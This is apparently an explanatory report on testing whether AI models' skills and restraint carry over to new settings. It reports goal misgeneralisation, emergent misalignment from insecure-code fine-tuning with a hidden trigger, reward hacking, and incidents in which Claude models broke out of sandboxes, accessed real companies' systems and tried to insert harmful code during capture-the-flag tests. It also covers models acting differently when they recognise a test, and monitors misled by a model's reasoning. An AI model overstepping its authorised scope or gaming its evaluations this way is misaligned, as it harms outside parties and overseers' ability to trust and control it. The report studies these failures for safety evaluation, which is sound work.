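transfer gap = (90 − 60) − (85 − 75) = 20 points

People's scores fell by ten points, so about ten points of the model's fall may come from the new rules being harder. The other 20 points are specific to the model.

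To find the margin of error, the tester calculates p(1 − p) ÷ 200 for each cell, where p is the share of correct answers, and adds the four results. The total is 0.0032, and its square root, the standard error, is 0.057, or 5.7 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95 per cent margin of about 11 points, so the gap probably lies between 9 and 31 points.

Comparing drops in percentage points can mislead when two groups start from different levels, but the model's drop is also larger than people's when measured in odds. The model's odds of a correct answer fall by a factor of 6, from 9:1 to 1.5:1, while people's odds fall by a factor of 1.9.

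The margin is too small if the answers are not independent. Asking the model 20 questions ten times each does not give 200 independent answers, because a model that gets a question wrong once will often get it wrong again. Answers from the same person may also be related. If 20 people in each human cell answered ten questions each, and each person's answers had a correlation of 0.2, the margin would grow from 11 to about 15 points.

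A gap of 20 points could still have several causes. Comparing the model with the human group accounts for the task's difficulty, but the model may have lost the policy from its context window halfway through, or the grader may have applied the usual rules by mistake. Researchers need to run the checks in the first table before they call the gap a failure of transfer.

### If there is no gap

Suppose the tester had planned a second round with a harness that keeps the whole policy in view, and in that round the model scores 90 per cent on the familiar rules and 88 per cent on the unfamiliar ones. The gap has shrunk to two points, which suggests that most of the original gap came from lost information.

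The two-point gap still has a margin of about 10.5 points, so the results are compatible with anything from a gap of nearly 13 points to an advantage for the model of almost nine. A tester who wants to rule out gaps larger than a few points needs a bigger test. Narrowing the margin to five points would take nearly 900 independent answers in each cell. The tester should also decide in advance how large a gap must be to matter to the company.

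Even a precise null result would apply only to this change of rules in this harness. The model might fail with claims in an unfamiliar format, or with a policy that contradicts itself. The result also would not prove transfer, because the developer may have trained the model on thousands of invented expense policies, including some with limits that change by the day of the week.

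## Do a system's goals and restraints carry over as far as its skills?

The expense-claims test scores only whether the model decided each claim correctly. If the model settles an unclear claim by reading a colleague's private messages, which its instructions forbid, and reaches the right decision, the test records a success. A tester who wants to know whether good conduct carries over to new contexts also has to check what goals the model pursued and which limits it kept to.

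Goal misgeneralisation is a failure in which a system stays competent in a new context but pursues a goal its developers did not intend. It differs from a loss of skill, in which the system pursues the intended goal but does it badly.

### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles, and rewarded it for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

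In training, the goals "get the coin" and "go to the end" required the same moves and earned the same reward, so nothing favoured one over the other. More levels of the same kind would not have helped, but the agent missed the coin much less often when the researchers had moved it in even a small share of the training levels.

Here, "goal" describes the agent's behaviour and doesn't imply an aim in any richer sense. The agent also had no instructions, whereas a user can tell a current language model to get the coin, which removes the ambiguity about what it should pursue. But instructions rarely list everything a model must not do along the way, so it can still be unclear which means are acceptable.

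### Narrow training that changed conduct everywhere

Training on one subject can also change a model's behaviour on very different ones. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) named this effect in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20 per cent of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, here meaning that they expressed harmful aims or gave harmful advice. Some said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

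Models in two control conditions gave almost no misaligned answers. One was fine-tuned on secure code, and the other on the same insecure code but in examples where the user had asked for it for a security class. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause the effect, which seems to have depended on the model learning to deceive the user. In another version, the model wrote insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt. Its misaligned answers then appeared almost only with the trigger, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have seen almost none of them.

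The researchers picked the eight questions, and the rate was lower on a wider set, so the 20 per cent figure is not a general rate of bad conduct.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) later found patterns of activity inside the model that corresponded to a "toxic" character. Strengthening or weakening these patterns changed the model's behaviour, and training on a few hundred good examples was enough to restore normal behaviour. This suggests that the narrow training had brought out a character the model had already learned in pre-training.

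MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, found a similar effect from reward hacking, or earning a reward by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also behaved badly elsewhere. In line with the security class result, telling a model during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented this spread, although the model still cheated.

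The effect still appears in recent models. In September 2026 Anthropic tested nine models on a simulated task that they could complete only by attacking an outside platform. Eight ordinary Claude models never attacked it, but the ninth, a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to reward hack, did in 38 per cent of runs.

### Exercises that reached real systems

The most serious recent evidence comes from accidents during testing. Anthropic describes four, covering seven test runs, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to retrieve secret text from a fictional target. The prompts said the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. No prompt specified which systems were in scope, and the safeguards that normally block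 cyberattacks were off.

The models' skills carried over well. Claude Mythos 5 kept going for almost 1,900 actions, got past obstacles nobody had designed for the exercise, and got into a real security company's live database.

To find out why, Anthropic replayed the transcripts. Researchers copied a transcript up to a chosen point, edited what the model had seen, and let it continue with simulated responses. The results for Claude Opus 4.7, which had mistaken a real company for a fictional one with nearly the same name, were clear:

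| Added to the transcript | Replays in which the model acted on the real system |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the company was real | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Evidence that the company was real made no difference because Opus 4.7 already identified it as real 89 per cent of the time. But the model also said 75 per cent of the time that it had permission. When researchers asked who had given that permission, it acknowledged every time that nobody had. It held back once the lack of permission was obvious, but it hardly ever checked for itself whether it had permission.

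Mythos 5, by contrast, went outside its sandbox, the closed environment set up for the exercise, in about 45 per cent of replays of one decision point, whether or not it saw signs that the internet was real. Those signs raised the share of replays in which it said the internet was or might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent. It gave up its original plan every time only when told outright that the system was live on the public internet, and in 22 per cent of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

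A third model, an internal research model, spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. In the original run, it stopped when it recognised a real company's name. Stopping may have been luck, because it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of replays from the same point. But when the instructions offered a penalty-free way to abandon an impossible task, it always gave up within four turns of losing its target.

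### The UK institute's replays

A separate incident occurred at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, this time in a test that deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to insert harmful code into a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

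Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed that case without an internet connection. They edited the summary that had replaced the earlier part of the conversation, adding as many as 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. For each version, they let the model continue the task and separately asked it whether attacking would be harmful and out of scope.

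The edits changed Mythos 5's answers but not its actions. After about four edits, it usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but after all 16 it still attacked in every replay. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate could be from about 3 to 31 per cent.

Other models showed the same mismatch. Six of the seven models that Järviniemi and colleagues compared often attacked in conditions where they said an attack would harm real people. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5. But the size of the mismatch depends partly on how the question is worded. When the models were simply asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 clearly acted against their own answers.

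### Failed restraint or failed recognition?

The two explanations call for different remedies. A model needs better judgement about its surroundings if it doesn't recognise a real system, and training in when to stop if it does recognise one but carries on.

Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but misjudged what it had permission to do, so its failure was mostly one of recognition, made worse by carelessness. Mythos 5's case is harder to classify. When separate copies of the model assessed each piece of evidence from the incident individually, they judged that 79 per cent of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated only about 1 per cent of the evidence that way. Anthropic concludes that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue. The model could recognise the context but mostly did not while working on the task.

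Failed recognition cannot fully explain Mythos 5's behaviour either. In another set of replays, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent when three turns had passed since. The rule was just as clear after three turns, so the model's own recent activity seems to have influenced it more than the rule did, much as a model's earlier mistakes in a long calculation can lead it to make more.

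Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training, which is meant to make it act as its developers intend, may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. The evidence is consistent with this, but asking the model about harm also draws its attention to harm, which may explain some of the difference. The replays also start after the model had settled on its plan, when stopping is harder than it would have been to avoid the plan from the start.

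In these incidents, the models were still pursuing the task they had been given, and Anthropic found no sign of any goal beyond it. The limit on how to pursue the task failed to carry over, so this is not quite goal misgeneralisation in the CoinRun sense. Training may have left that limit ambiguous, much as the fixed coin left the goal ambiguous in CoinRun. Most training environments are simulations, so a model that concludes "this is only a simulation" during training is usually right. In about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model used that conclusion to justify reckless or dishonest acts. But this became less common as training went on, so training was probably not steadily rewarding it, and Anthropic did not find a single root cause.

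### Scoring conduct separately from competence

Like the expense test, a test of restraint should change one thing at a time, but it should score competence and conduct separately. The change could be to the software, the length of the earlier work, or how recently someone stated the limit. Some items should have a permitted solution. Others should have none, but offer an easy forbidden one. In the expense example, the missing receipt might be in a folder that the model has been told not to open. The results might look like this:

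| | Familiar software | Unfamiliar software |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes the task when a permitted route exists | 90% | 88% |
| Keeps out of the folder when there is no permitted route | 95% | 60% |

This model's skill has carried over almost completely, but its restraint has not. To find out why, the tester can ask whether the folder is off limits, using separate copies of the model so that the question doesn't act as a reminder during the task. If the copies nearly always answer yes in both settings, the model can recognise that the rule applies but breaks it anyway. If correct answers also drop to 60 per cent with the unfamiliar software, the model may have failed to recognise that the rule applied.

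Neither score is enough by itself. A model would get a perfect conduct score if it refused all work or was too weak to open the folder. In its simulated attack on an outside platform, Anthropic made the forbidden steps simple so that the test measured willingness instead of skill.

Graders should also assess the model's actions without its explanations. One of Anthropic's automatic monitors flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent.

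A model can become more skilled without becoming less restrained. OpenAI reported scores for both skill and restraint when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. One test measured how often models facing a difficult or impossible task go beyond the target they are authorised to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without production safeguards, and Astra 0 per cent. The success rate for turning known software flaws into working exploits rose from 30.3 per cent for Sol to 42.4 per cent for Astra.

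However, even zero violations in 100 independent runs would be compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 3 per cent. The test also covered a danger OpenAI already knew about, because the company had designed it in response to an earlier incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to say that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

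Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that in its own simulations Astra made unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Both findings can be true, because the scenarios differ. If so, Astra's restraint depends heavily on the context, and a buyer should not generalise from either test alone.

### When a model recognises the test

Conduct is harder to test than skill because a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Suppose a model recognises 60 per cent of test runs and never breaks a rule in those, but does so in 20 per cent of the others. The measured rate will be 8 per cent, but the rate in ordinary use, where there is no test to recognise, would be 20 per cent.

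Models' suspicion that they are being tested may already affect published results. Järviniemi and colleagues think Opus 5.5 may have behaved well partly because it suspected more often that its alignment was being evaluated, since models that suspected this generally did not attack. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it recognised the simulation too often. The AI Security Institute likewise could not rule out that awareness of the test had changed its results on whether models sabotage safety research.

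Recognising a simulation can also make conduct worse. Anthropic built a simulation of the incidents in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. In all of the harmful runs, the model had said that at least part of the situation was fake. Because it was right, it is hard to know what it would have done in a real situation.

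A model's suspicion that its conduct is being checked tends to lower the measured rate of harm, while a belief that nothing in the scenario is real tends to raise it. Testers can't assume that the two effects cancel out. Sorting runs by what the model wrote about being tested helps a little, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. It would be more informative to vary the clues that give a test away while keeping everything else fixed.

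Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad conduct as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. The incidents support this recommendation, since Mythos 5 also said it was in a simulation when the systems were real.

Tests based on ordinary work may be harder to recognise as tests. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misconduct as GPT-5.6 Sol. This improvement was much smaller than the fall from 48 per cent to zero.

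### Restraint that did carry over

The best evidence that restraint can generalise comes from a comparison of two versions of Mythos 5. Both started from the same point partway through reinforcement learning, but Anthropic trained one with a wider set of exercises on respecting limits. In some of these, the task was impossible and the model earned a reward only for accepting that. Researchers then tested both versions on scenarios that were not in the training and graded their reasoning for bias from 1 (best) to 10. The version with the wider set of exercises averaged about 2.8, the final Mythos 5 about 4.1, and their common starting point about 5.2.

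Anthropic had left early versions of these exercises out of the final model's training, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy. It now considers that a mistake. Biased reasoning also fell in Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, although the company was not yet tracking it closely when it trained them. The improvement probably came from training aimed at other things, as would happen if good conduct generalised.

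OpenAI tested a different kind of restraint, the refusal to help with harmful requests. It ran Astra against automated attackers that try to talk a model into helping, including some that OpenAI had kept out of training and that differed considerably from the training attackers. Astra resisted them better than earlier models did. However, this shows resistance to outside pressure, and nobody was pressing Mythos 5 to go out of bounds.

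The same model can still show restraint in one setting and much less in another. Anthropic tested models on programming tasks that could be finished only by crossing a sandbox boundary. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59 per cent of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. But Mythos 5.1 did something severely harmful in 33 per cent of the simulated capture-the-flag runs. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad conduct in those runs, so the rate would probably be lower in a fixed environment. Even so, a developer who had run only the programming tests would have had no warning of this behaviour.
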